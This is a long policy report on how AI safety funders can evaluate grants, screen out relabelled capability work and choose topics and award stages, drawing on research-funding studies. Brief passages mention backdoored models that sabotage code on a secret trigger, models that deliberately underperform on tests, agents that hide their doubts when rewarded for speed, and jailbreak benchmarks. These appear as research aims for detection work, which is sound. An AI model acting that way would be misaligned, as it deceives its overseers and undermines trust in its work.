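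Even when a lottery decides who gets a grant, the comparison can be weakened if winners don't use the money or losers don't answer the follow-up surveys. Frontier Economics searched for randomised trials of research and innovation grants and found one, a UK scheme that gave small firms vouchers of up to £5,000 to buy expert help. Over 6,600 firms applied and about 3,100 won, but a third of the winners never used their voucher. The follow-up surveys reached 1,107 winners and only 356 losers, although more firms had lost than won. The evaluators found that a voucher made firms more likely to win other innovation funding, but they found no lasting effect on patents or trademarks. With so few losers in the sample, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

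Many funders now use partial lotteries, mostly to save time or reduce bias. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) lists New Zealand's Health Research Council, the Swiss National Science Foundation, the European Research Council and the Austrian Science Fund, among others. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, added a lottery to Experiment!, a scheme that supported 183 high-risk projects between 2013 and 2021. Mareike Knoke, writing for the foundation, reports that the researchers who monitored it found a more diverse group of grantees. DORA (2025), which campaigns for better research assessment, concluded from the same scheme that a lottery on its own is free of bias and saves work, but ignores quality and gives applicants no feedback.

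The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has drawn lots for its small grants of up to £10,000 since 2022. It reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, with about 60% passing the quality threshold and entering the draw. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, found that the increase was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian applicants. The academy's head told Times Higher Education (2025) that rejected applicants accept the outcome more readily. If applications to the example AI safety scheme rose by the same proportion, the funder would have to sift more than 1,400 instead of 800, and most of the extra applicants would be wasting their time.

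The most sceptical assessment of partial lotteries comes from the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on how the country funds research. In *A year in metascience (2025)*, the unit reported on its own trials and simulations and found too little evidence to call partial lotteries a highly effective funding tool. That finding concerns whether a lottery is a better way to run a funding competition. A funder can accept it and still hold a draw once to learn whether its grants work.

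### Does a lottery throw away expert judgement?

Critics object that a draw ignores what reviewers know, and recent evidence shows that reviewers' average scores contain information even about work they reject. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) took 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine-learning conference and compared rules for picking those that other researchers later cited most. Choosing the papers with the highest average review score beat a lottery at every number of extra places tested. When the extra places came to 10% of the number accepted, it also beat choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, by 7.75 percentile points in later citations.

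But Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, while a funder would draw only from proposals close to the funding line, where scores separate applicants much less well. He reviews the evidence for this. An Australian study found that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them. When extra US money in 2009 let one health institute fund 165 projects below its usual line, those projects produced about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 projects above it. Reviewers may also be better at judging finished papers than plans.

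A poorly designed lottery wastes reviewers' judgement. Many funders draw at random from every proposal above a minimum standard, and *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this can fund a weak proposal while rejecting a clearly stronger one. Sorting proposals into bands to fund, enter in the draw or reject reduces the problem, but a small change in score can then move a proposal into a different band. Using real review data, Goldberg and colleagues found that a one-point change in a single review could shift an applicant's chance of winning by more than 0.3.

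Their solution is to let the chance of winning rise steadily with the score. In their example, four candidates compete for two awards, with chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. An evaluator can still use such a draw if the funder records each applicant's chance. A loser who had a 0.8 chance of winning counts five times in the comparison group (1 ÷ 0.2), because only one in five such applicants loses. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, so a scheme as small as the example scheme should probably give everyone in the middle band the same chance.

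More reviewers would also help. The UK Metascience Unit found that consistency between reviewers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. For 100 shortlisted proposals, going from three reviewers to nine would require 600 extra reviews, and the field has few experienced people to write them.

### What the example scheme could detect

A test's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Suppose the outcome is whether a team publishes a sound piece of safety research within three years, and 30% of losers do so. The smallest difference that the funder could reliably detect is roughly:

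**D = 2.8 × √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

D is the difference between winners and losers in the share who reach the outcome, p is that share among losers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of winners and losers. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives 80% power. With 60 winners and 40 near misses, p × (1 − p) is 0.21 and 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ is 0.0417. The square root of their product is 0.094, and multiplying by 2.8 gives a D of 26 percentage points.

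The grants would therefore have to raise the success rate from 30% to about 56%. If they raised it to 45%, which most funders would be very pleased with, the test would miss the effect nearly two times in three. The funder could therefore learn very little from a finding of "no significant effect" in one round.

| Comparison | Winners | Losers | Smallest difference reliably detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
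| All shortlisted applicants, one round | 60 | 40 | 26 points |
| All shortlisted applicants, three rounds | 180 | 120 | 15 points |
| Middle band with a lottery, one round | 20 | 20 | 41 points |
| Middle band with a lottery, three rounds | 60 | 60 | 23 points |

Comparing all 60 winners with all 40 losers gives a more precise estimate, as the table shows, but it is fair only if the funder draws lots across the whole shortlist or adjusts well for scores. Drawing lots only within the middle band gives a fairer but much less precise comparison. Regression discontinuity is even less precise for the same number of applicants, because the evaluator must use some of the data to separate the effect of the grant from the effect of rank.

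Other funders reduce the measured effect further. If a quarter of rejected applicants get equivalent money elsewhere, a true effect of 20 points appears as 15. The smaller figure is the right one for additionality, since those applicants' projects did not depend on the scheme, but the funder needs a larger sample to detect it.

The main way to detect smaller differences is to pool results. Pooling three rounds lowers the detectable difference to 15 points, but a scheme like the Alignment Project may never reach a third round, so AI safety funders may need to pool across schemes instead. That works only if they agree in advance to measure the same outcomes and keep the same records. Canada's first ten Catalyst Grants are too few for a test of their own, but they could add to a shared one. Records of teams' earlier work also help. When the outcome is a count or a score, and past output explains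 half of the variation in later output, adjusting for past output shrinks the detectable difference by about 30%.

A funder should not confuse this test with a trial of whether lotteries choose better research than panels. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) calculated what such a trial would need at a large British health funder in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* Detecting a moderate improvement with 90% power would take 264 funded studies from 1,320 applications. At 180 suitable applications a year, allocation alone would last 7.3 years, and the final results would arrive around year 17.

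### Outcomes that suit safety research

Four outcomes are better measures of a safety scheme than the patents and venture capital used to evaluate SBIR. A team that proves a popular monitoring method does not work has done something valuable, but it will have nothing to patent or sell.

The quickest outcome to check is whether the project went ahead. In the British survey of Horizon 2020 applicants, 46% of unsuccessful applicants said their project had survived in some form. Nearly every winner's project should go ahead, so the gap between winners and losers could exceed 50 percentage points, which is large enough to detect in one round. Checking a year after the awards gives a direct estimate of deadweight, but it does not show whether the research was any good.

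Safety publications take two or three years to appear after the award. The evaluator should count preprints, software and negative results as well as journal articles. Readers who do not know which teams won should judge which work is sound and which concerns safety. They need to count all of a team's safety work, whether or not it names the grant, because a losing team has no grant to name. Otherwise a winner could appear to have produced new work by crediting the grant for papers it would have written anyway.

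Use by developers or regulators is the outcome closest to the grants' purpose. An AI company might adopt a team's test before releasing a model, or a regulator might cite it in guidance. Evaluators can look for such cases in the safety reports that companies publish with new models, but companies may use a method without saying so. Such use is also rare. If 5% of losing applicants achieve it, the winners' rate would have to be at least 17% for a test of the example scheme to detect the difference. It is better to treat these cases as supporting evidence, each with a named user who can explain what changed.

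The fourth outcome is the share of researchers who still work on safety two years after the grant ends. Evaluators can check this from public profiles, even for unfunded applicants who ignore surveys, although a job title may not show whether someone at an AI company works on safety. Counting people instead of projects also enlarges the sample, to 300 in the example scheme with three researchers per team. Teammates tend to make similar choices, however, and if the correlation between them is 0.3, the smallest detectable difference is about 19 percentage points.

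Stafford and colleagues stress that evaluators must choose the main outcome, and how to measure it, before the results come in. A funder that tests three unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 14% chance of at least one false success, and it will be tempted to announce that result. For the example scheme, project survival is the sensible main measure after one round, and publications become the main measure once several rounds or schemes have been pooled.

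### What to write into the forms

A grant agreement binds only the winners, so the terms that cover losers belong in the application form. Every applicant should agree to:

- let the funder keep their scores and share them, without names, with independent evaluators for a stated number of years
- give a lasting researcher identifier, such as an ORCID number, for each named team member
- list the team's safety work over the previous three years and any other funding it has or is seeking for the project
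- answer a five-minute survey after one and three years, whatever the decision. Paying losers for their replies would cost little compared with the grants.

The grant agreement should also require winners to submit a yearly list of everything the project produced, including failed experiments, and the names of any outside users. Winners should also report who worked on the project, where they went afterwards, and any later funding for the same research. These duties should last at least two years after the final payment so that the funder can still track the winners when results begin to appear.

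The funder should record every reviewer's score before and after discussion, the final ranking, the funding line, the reason for each exception and, if it uses a lottery, each applicant's chance of winning. It should also schedule the evaluation so that results are ready before the next spending decision. FAS's *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement*, a reflection on evaluation in the US government, reports that studies routinely finished after the budget decisions they were meant to inform. If ministers will decide on a second round 18 months after the first awards, the one-year survey will be the only evidence ready in time.

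## Telling safety research from relabelled work

A funder that has planned its evaluation still has to decide which applications are safety research. Almost any AI project has some connection to safety, and applicants know what the funder hopes to read. Four teams could each submit a proposal called "Making AI agents more trustworthy" and be planning completely different projects. (An agent is an AI system that carries out whole tasks, such as booking travel or writing software.)

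| Type of work | What the team would do | Who would pay without the grant |
|---|---|---|
| New safety work | A university group that has never studied agents tests whether they hide failed steps from users | Probably nobody |
| Planned safety work | A safety nonprofit runs the same test, which is already in this year's budget | The nonprofit's donors |
| Routine product work | A software firm checks its customer-service agent against legal requirements before launch | The firm, which cannot sell the agent otherwise |
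| Capability work described as safety | A laboratory trains agents to finish longer tasks, on the argument that an agent that makes fewer mistakes is safer | The laboratory or its investors, perhaps later |

Only the university's project gives the funder what it wants to buy. The nonprofit's test is sound safety research, so reviewers who look only at content will approve it, and the grant will pay for work that would have been done anyway. The firm's checks protect its customers, but the law already requires the firm to do them. The laboratory might need the grant, but the project would make its agents better at finishing long tasks, so an agent that misbehaves could do more damage.

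The funder can offer the nonprofit money for an experiment its budget doesn't cover, but it should turn down the laboratory. Many proposals mix the types, so reviewers should classify each part of the budget. If a £500,000 project contains £300,000 of new safety work and £200,000 of routine testing, the funder can offer £300,000.

### How much relabelling happens when money depends on it

Nobody has measured relabelling in AI safety grants. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides one of the clearest measurements elsewhere, using firms' tax records to study a Chinese tax break. After 2008, firms the government certified as high-tech paid 15% tax on profits instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, large firms had to spend at least 3% of sales on research, medium-sized firms 4% and small firms 6%.

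A firm just short of its threshold had a lot to gain. For example, suppose a large firm had sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and research spending of 8.7 million, or 2.9% of sales. If it reported another 0.3 million of research and met the other conditions, such as employing enough graduates, it would save 3 million in tax.

Chen and colleagues used a method called *bunching*. They counted how many firms reported each level of research spending. Without the tax break, the count should fall smoothly as the level rises, because few firms spend heavily on research. They found too few firms just below each threshold and a spike just above it. To estimate how many firms had raised their reported spending to qualify, they compared the actual counts with a smooth curve based on firms further from the threshold. Small firms bunched only at 6%, medium-sized firms only at 4% and large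 firms only at 3%, which leaves little doubt that the tax break was the cause. In 2011 the tax break raised the reported research spending of large firms around the threshold by about 25%.

Reported research spending can rise because firms do more research or because they relabel other expenses as research. Chinese company accounts helped the researchers tell the two apart because they list research as an administrative expense, alongside managers' pay, travel and office equipment. If a firm files a travel bill under research, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. These dropped abruptly at every threshold. For large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

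The researchers then fitted a model of firms' choices to these patterns and estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research spending. They acknowledge that some of this may be innocent. A firm might really have moved money from office costs to research, or begun to record research it used to overlook.

If 24.2% of the example scheme's money went to relabelled work, the loss would be about £7.3 million, or more than 14 average awards. The true share could be lower, because reviewers read a description of each project, which a tax return does not contain, so relabelling should be harder. It could also be higher, because it is harder to tell a reliability project from a safety project than to tell a travel bill from research.

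The study is useful to a grant funder whatever the true share is. The researchers detected relabelling by looking for the category that shrank, and a funder can similarly ask what a team will stop doing when its safety work grows. Their simulations also suggest that governments deter relabelling better by monitoring a few firms closely than by spreading the same effort over many, so the example scheme should examine its 100 shortlisted proposals thoroughly instead of checking all 800 lightly.

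### When the funder counts labels

Funders can mislead themselves with labels too. The EU promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. To track progress, officials tagged each type of spending 100%, 40% or 0%, for a significant, moderate or negligible contribution to climate goals, and counted that share of the money. A €10 million programme tagged 40% added €4 million to the climate total, whatever it achieved. The European Commission eventually reported €216 billion of climate spending, just over 20% of the budget.

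The European Court of Auditors concluded in a 2022 report that this total was at least €72 billion too high and that the true share was nearer 13%. Most of the excess came from farm subsidies. A year earlier, the auditors had found that the Commission counted about €100 billion of farm spending as climate action although emissions from farming had not fallen since 2010. Officials also subtracted nothing from the climate total for spending that increased emissions.

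An AI safety funder could overstate its spending on safety research if it counted a fixed share of every award with "safety" in the title. For example, if a £500,000 project includes one safety experiment that costs £50,000, counting 40% of the award would give £200,000 of safety research, four times the real amount. The funder can avoid this by adding up only the parts of each budget that reviewers classified as safety work.

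### Whether targeted money changes what scientists study

Relabelling is tempting partly because a real change of direction is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied calls in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set money aside for topics it had chosen. He scored how closely each call resembled scientists' earlier papers, then looked at who applied. To get a scientist to take on a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work, NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding. An early version of the paper, quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*The elasticity of science*, 2018), put the extra funding needed at $1 million a year.

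One standard deviation is a small step. In an example from Myers, a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would want the fourfold increase to work next on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV instead of one against dengue. Familiarity also mattered far more than money in decisions to apply. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call has roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile has. Targeted calls may still be worth their price, because Myers found signs that more productive scientists pursued them.

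*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared winners of US clean-energy grants with a matched group of scientists. After the award, the winners' papers moved closer to the topic of the grant. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that tries to recruit scientists from other fields, and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation.

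Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, could also compare winners with losers. They studied 21 calls on chosen topics from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which drew 1,234 applications and led to 152 awards. They measured how closely the titles and abstracts of each scientist's papers resembled the text of the call, from five years before the call to five years after. Applicants moved towards the call by 0.12 standard deviations more than similar scientists who had not applied, but winners moved no further than losers.

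Mancuso and Broström think that writing an application gives people ideas and collaborators, which they keep even if they don't win the grant. Scientists may also apply because they are already turning to the topic. In the later journal version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso does not claim to have fully separated these explanations.

Two European studies compared targeted grants with open ones, in which applicants choose the problem. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with targeted grants changed direction more, but both groups tended to drift back to their old interests when the money ran out. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a Research on Research Institute (RoRI)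 study of Swiss and Norwegian programmes, found no clear evidence that targeted grants produce larger shifts than open ones. Papers that credited a targeted grant did have a distinctive focus, but the same scientists' wider output changed only gradually.

RoRI's result is probably not due to a small sample. In *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, Brady, Traag and colleagues describe a collection of more than 10,000 targeted and 80,000 open grants for the wider project, which also includes a Danish foundation.

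Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. The energy study compared winners with similar scientists, so its result probably includes the effect of whatever led the winners to apply. The Swedish applicants also moved further than non-applicants, and the effect disappeared only when the researchers compared winners with unsuccessful applicants. The British study found a larger shift among winners of targeted grants than among winners of open grants, and RoRI did not, but neither found that targeted grants permanently move people much further. According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers also found that NIH winners moved towards the topic of the call and that this effect faded within about five years.

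The Swedish and energy studies both measure how similar texts are, so a scientist who adopts the funder's vocabulary can appear to have changed subject. Some of the measured change could therefore be relabelling.

An AI safety funder should therefore expect a narrow call to attract mainly people who already work in related fields, so paying for safety work they had already planned is a bigger worry than funding complete impostors. If it wants newcomers, it should recruit them deliberately, as ARPA-E does, and give them enough time and money to learn the field. Applying may also nudge rejected teams towards safety research, a benefit that a comparison of winners with losers would miss, although a shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small.

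### Whether a safety score just rises with capability

A team can change its topic without making AI any safer. For example, it might publish papers on "truthful AI" but produce only a better-informed model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed checking for this by testing whether scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) simply rise as AI models become more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, and they list the wish to appeal to grantmakers among its causes.

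The researchers began with the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into one capability score using *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of tests that best spreads the models apart. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

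A result of 100% means both rankings put the models in the same order, 0% means the rankings are unrelated, and −100% means the order is reversed. The capability tests averaged 67.5% when compared with each other. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Agreement with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
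| TruthfulQA | It does not repeat common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people of different groups alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −88% |

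Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A company could raise its ETHICS score by training a larger model, then present the gain as an improvement in the model's ethics. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a company that reports less of it has probably worked on the problem specifically.

These figures describe older models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than today's, and the agreement can change over time. Ren and colleagues found that ANLI, a set of language problems designed to fool the best models of its day, had become almost indistinguishable from a general ability test. They advise developers to repeat the check as training methods change.

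Several of the same researchers later followed their own advice when they built *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). They establish what a model believes and then pressure it to say something else, which separates honesty from knowledge. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A funder can therefore reasonably ask for measures that separate safety from capability, at least for honesty.

The original test judges benchmarks, and a funder has to judge proposals, which don't have results yet. But it can ask applicants to plan for a safety gain at equal capability:

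**Gain = S − E**

S is the safety score of the team's system after the project, and E is the score expected of an ordinary system with the same capability. Suppose models with a capability score of 50 usually score 60 on a safety test, and those with a capability score of 55 usually score 66. A project takes a typical model from 50 to 55 on capability and from 60 to 70 on safety. Six of the ten extra safety points are expected from the higher capability, so the gain at equal capability is four points.

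The simplest way to make this comparison is to test the same model with and without the team's method and check that its general ability hasn't changed. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have often abandoned norms of this kind in follow-up work. A funder can make the comparison binding by putting it in the grant agreement.

### Safety work that also makes AI more capable

Some useful safety work also makes models more capable, and a funder that allowed no such side effect would reject it. For example, when developers began to train models on human preferences, the models produced fewer harmful replies and became much more useful to customers.

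The hardest case is *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues argue that much of this research amounts to general capability work, because researchers measure it with difficult question-answering tests. Scores on two such tests, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations of 78% and 89% with general capability. Supporters reply that people will need such methods to correct a superhuman system.

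Each side is right about some projects, as research on AI debate shows. If an experiment shows only that a judge answers more science questions correctly after hearing models argue, it doesn't separate safety from capability. But if one model deliberately argues for a wrong answer and the researchers count how often the judge catches it, they have measured something that a more capable model would not automatically provide.

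Ren and colleagues also argue that when a safety property reliably improves as models grow, researchers should work on something else, because the next models will have it anyway. This is a good argument about models' honest mistakes, but it is weaker for deliberate misbehaviour, since a model that knows the right answer can still withhold it. It also offers little to people who rely on today's models.

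When safety work raises capability, the funder should ask whether the extra capability is dangerous in itself. In the 2024 results, more capable models had more knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

### A screening procedure

The example scheme could screen its 100 shortlisted proposals in three steps before the panel scores them. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, so the funder should test it by hiding a few ordinary product plans among the proposals and checking whether reviewers spot them.

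Staff delete the title, the introduction, the team's name and words such as "safe", "aligned" and "responsible" from each proposal, but keep the description of what the team will build, run and measure. They also replace technical terms with plain descriptions, so "detecting deceptive alignment" becomes "testing whether a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching". Two reviewers then mark each part of the budget as safety research, routine product work or capability work. Removing the names guards against what Ren and colleagues call "safety by association", which means treating anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. At half an hour per reading, this step takes 100 hours of reviewers' time for 100 proposals.

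**The funder should compare the proposal with the team's last three years of work.** The application form already asks for the team's safety work, and the funder should also ask for its other projects and, for companies, product plans. The comparison helps separate new safety work from work the team already planned, which the stripped text cannot do. If the proposal continues the team's existing safety research, the funder should ask what the grant would add. If it continues product development in new vocabulary, it is probably relabelled. If it resembles nothing the team has done, it is probably new, but Myers's results suggest that moving into a new area will be hard, so the team should include someone who knows the field.

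Reviewers should compare methods and experiments rather than summaries, because applicants write their summaries to match the call. They should also ask what the team will stop doing, because a company can add four "safety researchers" by changing the job titles of four people in its testing department.

Funders can ask applicants to name the safety property their project will improve by completing this sentence: "At the end of the project, this system will be better at X, according to measure Y, than an equally capable system." Applicants also state which result would show that the project had failed, so that auditors can check for it afterward.

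Some good projects have no benchmark to name. Ren and colleagues left out areas without established tests, including the detection of hidden backdoors and research on the inner workings of models. Economic theory also lacks established tests. Applicants in these areas can state which guarantee they hope to prove, or which decision by a developer or regulator their result would change.

If a proposal does badly on one step, the funder should question the applicants before rejecting it, because stripping the text can remove context that matters. The funder might give them a week to reply.

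### Two proposals

A university group asks for £480,000 to train models that sabotage code when they see a secret trigger, then compare three ways of catching them. With the safety wording removed, the project is to build programs with a known hidden fault and measure how often inspectors find it. Both reviewers mark it as safety research, because no customer wants a model that sabotages code and the comparison doesn't make any model more capable.

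The group has spent three years on rare software bugs and has never worked on AI. It has no other funder for the project, and it plans to hire one researcher with experience of AI monitoring. It will measure the share of sabotaged code that each method catches when only 1% of honest code triggers a false alarm, using the same models throughout. The project counts as new safety work, so it goes to the panel, which must still judge its quality.

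The second proposal is harder to classify. A company with 40 employees sells an AI agent that processes insurance claims, and it asks for £600,000 to make the agent recognise when it might be wrong and pass the claim to a person. Two reviewers read the proposal with the safety wording removed. One sees a product feature that insurers would pay for, while the other sees research on whether agents can report their own uncertainty, which matters far beyond insurance.

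The company's product plan includes the handover feature, due next year, so £350,000 of the budget would pay for routine work that the company intends to do anyway. The remaining £250,000 would pay for an experiment that is not in the plan, to test whether an agent starts to hide its doubts when its training rewards it for finishing claims quickly.

The company's first answer on equal capability is that its agent will make fewer wrong decisions. That isn't good enough, because a more capable model would also make fewer. The relevant property is *calibration*. A calibrated system is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The choice of measure makes a large difference. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure that mixes calibration with accuracy, agreed with accuracy by 95.5% across chat models, while root mean square calibration error, which isolates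 calibration, agreed by only 20.1%.

The company revises its answer to say it will train two versions of the same model, one with the reward for speed and one without, and compare their calibration error at equal accuracy. The funder offers £250,000 for the experiment if the company publishes the test and the results. The company must pay for the handover feature itself. If it refuses because it mainly wanted money for the feature, the funder can spend the £250,000 on another team.

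## Choosing topics, award sizes and stages

A funder can screen for relabelled work only among the proposals it receives, and those depend on how it words its topics, how much money it offers and whether it pays in one award or two. A *specified topic* defines the problem narrowly, while an *open topic* lets applicants propose the problem.

### Open and specified topics at the US Air Force

In 2018 the US Air Force began running specified and open topics side by side in its SBIR programme. Three times a year it published dozens of specified topics, such as "Safe, Large-Format Lithium-ion (Li-ion) Batteries for ICBMs", and one open topic, under which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared how the two kinds of award affected the winning firms.

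The comparison is unusually clean because officials judged all the proposals in the same way. Evaluators scored each one independently on technology, team and commercial potential, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. The researchers could therefore use regression discontinuity. The main sample in the 2024 manuscript by Howell, Rathje and colleagues was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. An open award was worth about $50,000 for three months' work, and a specified award $150,000 for nine months.

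| Outcome by early 2023 | Share of all firms in the sample | Effect of an open award | Effect of a specified award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | About +12 points | None |
| At least one new patent | 11.2% | +8.9 points | Negative, weakly significant |
| Further SBIR awards | 3.1% | None | About +9 points, weakly significant |

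The open awards cost a third as much and did more of what the Air Force wanted. Winning a specified award mainly helped a firm win more SBIR awards. The estimated 11.4-point effect on contracts is imprecise, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller, but the estimate stayed positive when the researchers changed the method. Specified awards also had no positive effect on the other outcomes between 2003 and 2016, before open topics existed, so their weak results were not simply due to open topics taking the good projects.

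Open topics might have done better only because they drew better firms. Of the open applicants, 9.7% already had venture capital, compared with 2.3% of the others. To test this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied for a specified topic before they applied for an open one. Among these firms, an open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by 15.1 percentage points and the chance of a highly original patent (one that draws on an unusually wide range of fields) by 10.7 points. The effect on venture capital was no longer significant after adjusting for the firms' age, size and technology, so that gain probably depends on who applies.

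The researchers also measured how varied the proposals under each specified topic were. Winning an award led to more patents and citations in the most varied third of topics than in the narrower ones, where winning reduced patenting. One of the narrowest topics was "Landing Gear Fatigue Model K Modification", and one of the most varied was "Wearable Device to Characterize Chemical Hazards for Total Exposure Health", which names a need and leaves the design to the applicant.

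An AI safety funder can write topics that are neither too narrow nor too broad, such as "Detect when a model deliberately does badly on a test." This leaves the method open but gives reviewers a safety property to check proposals against. "Adapt this monitoring tool to that model" is too narrow and may be out of date before the project starts. "Anything that makes AI safer" is so broad that almost every software company would qualify.

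### What a funder that is not a customer can copy

Howell and colleagues think the open awards worked in large part because the Air Force could buy what its winners developed. A start-up with an open award could show investors that a very large customer was interested. One winner, Aevum, which designs rockets launched from drones, received $50,000 in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. The contract arrived before a three-month study would normally have finished, so the award probably helped Aevum more by introducing it to a buyer than by paying for research. Howell and colleagues count any later defence contract as a success, even if it is unrelated to the technology in the original proposal.

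Few AI safety funders are customers on this scale. UK AISI might use a better method of finding hidden behaviour, and a regulator might adopt a new test, but a proof that a certain kind of oversight can't work is unlikely to find a large buyer. Open topics may therefore do less for safety theory than they did for drones and software.

Relabelling is a bigger obstacle. The Air Force encouraged firms to repurpose technology they were already developing for private customers. This benefits a military buyer because someone else has paid for most of the development. In a safety scheme, firms could do the same by relabelling existing work as safety research. The outcomes in the study would not reveal this, because a relabelled product can attract investors and earn patents. A safety funder should not expect gains of 9 to 12 points, nor treat such gains as evidence of safety research if they appear.

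Specifying topics does not prevent applicants from relabelling their work either. The EU's SME Instrument, a grant programme for small and medium-sized firms, at first divided its budget into themes such as health and security. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The SME Instrument in action* (2020), companies chose their theme based on which had the best success rate.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI safety is that the open topic drew a higher share of newcomers. Nearly all the firms that applied to it in 2020 were new to the Air Force programme, while about 60% of firms applying to specified topics in 2019 had won nothing from the programme in the previous three years. A safety funder that wants economists, cryptographers or hardware engineers to enter the field has good reason to avoid topics that only insiders would recognise.

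### Small awards before large ones

The US Department of Energy pays $150,000 for the first stage of an SBIR project (Phase I) and $1 million for the second (Phase II). *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that a Phase I award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reported that this chance rose from 10% to 19% and that the share of firms earning revenue rose from 52% to 63%.

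The money mattered most to firms that would have struggled to raise it elsewhere. The award raised the chance of raising venture capital by 13.6 percentage points for firms under ten years old and by 4.7 points for older ones. For solar companies, the chance rose from about 11% to 35%. The effect was also larger in years when venture capital was scarce. An AI safety funder should therefore expect more from giving £80,000 to a new university group than from giving the same sum to a well-funded laboratory.

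Howell found that, after accounting for whether a firm had won an award, officials' rankings barely predicted whether it would raise venture capital, so investors were probably not treating the award as a sign of quality. She concluded that the money helped because firms spent it on early tests. Oscilla Power, a wave-energy company in Seattle, won its award in May 2011 to test a prototype and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. If reviewers of AI safety proposals are no better at predicting success, a funder could learn more by paying for a short experiment than by asking for a longer proposal.

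### Who skipped the second stage

The second-stage award was more than six times as large as the first, but it had no consistent effect on venture capital, partly because many of the best firms never applied for it. About 37% of first-stage winners didn't apply, and 19% of these raised venture capital within two years of their first award. Among those who did apply, 9% of the losers and 8% of the winners did so.

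Firms told Howell that once they had private finance, government money was often not worth the burden of applying and reporting. Her later summary for NBER adds that the rules excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors. A company that changed its plan after learning from its first award that the plan was wrong could therefore lose its chance of a second.

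Because of these departures, the programme's largest awards went to a group that many of the most promising firms had already left. The departures also make the second-stage result harder to interpret. It applies only to the firms that stayed, so it does not show that a large award would have been useless to every firm.

The departures also reduced deadweight, since a firm that has just raised $5 million doesn't need $1 million from the government. In AI safety, however, private money may change what a team works on. A start-up that raises venture capital after a successful pilot on monitoring might drop the research and build a product. The funder should ask every team that leaves what it will do next, and offer a second award to those whose new backers won't pay for the safety work. It should also let teams change their method between stages.

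Howell proposed moving money from the second stage to the first. In 2012 the department spent $111.9 million on 111 second-stage awards and $38.3 million on 257 first-stage awards. She calculated that spending the second-stage money on first-stage awards instead would have supported about 750 more firms. Her proposal depends on having hundreds more good applicants, and an AI safety funder may run out of capable teams much sooner.

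### Why the European results went the other way

The EU modelled the SME Instrument on SBIR but got nearly the opposite result. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2024) also used regression discontinuity. Its 2022 manuscript covers the large development grants of €0.5 million to €2.5 million, for which firms submitted 14,904 applications between 2014 and 2017 and won 719. A grant raised a firm's chance of private investment by 7 to 11.7 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 4%, and raised a measure of citation-weighted patents by 15% to 31%.

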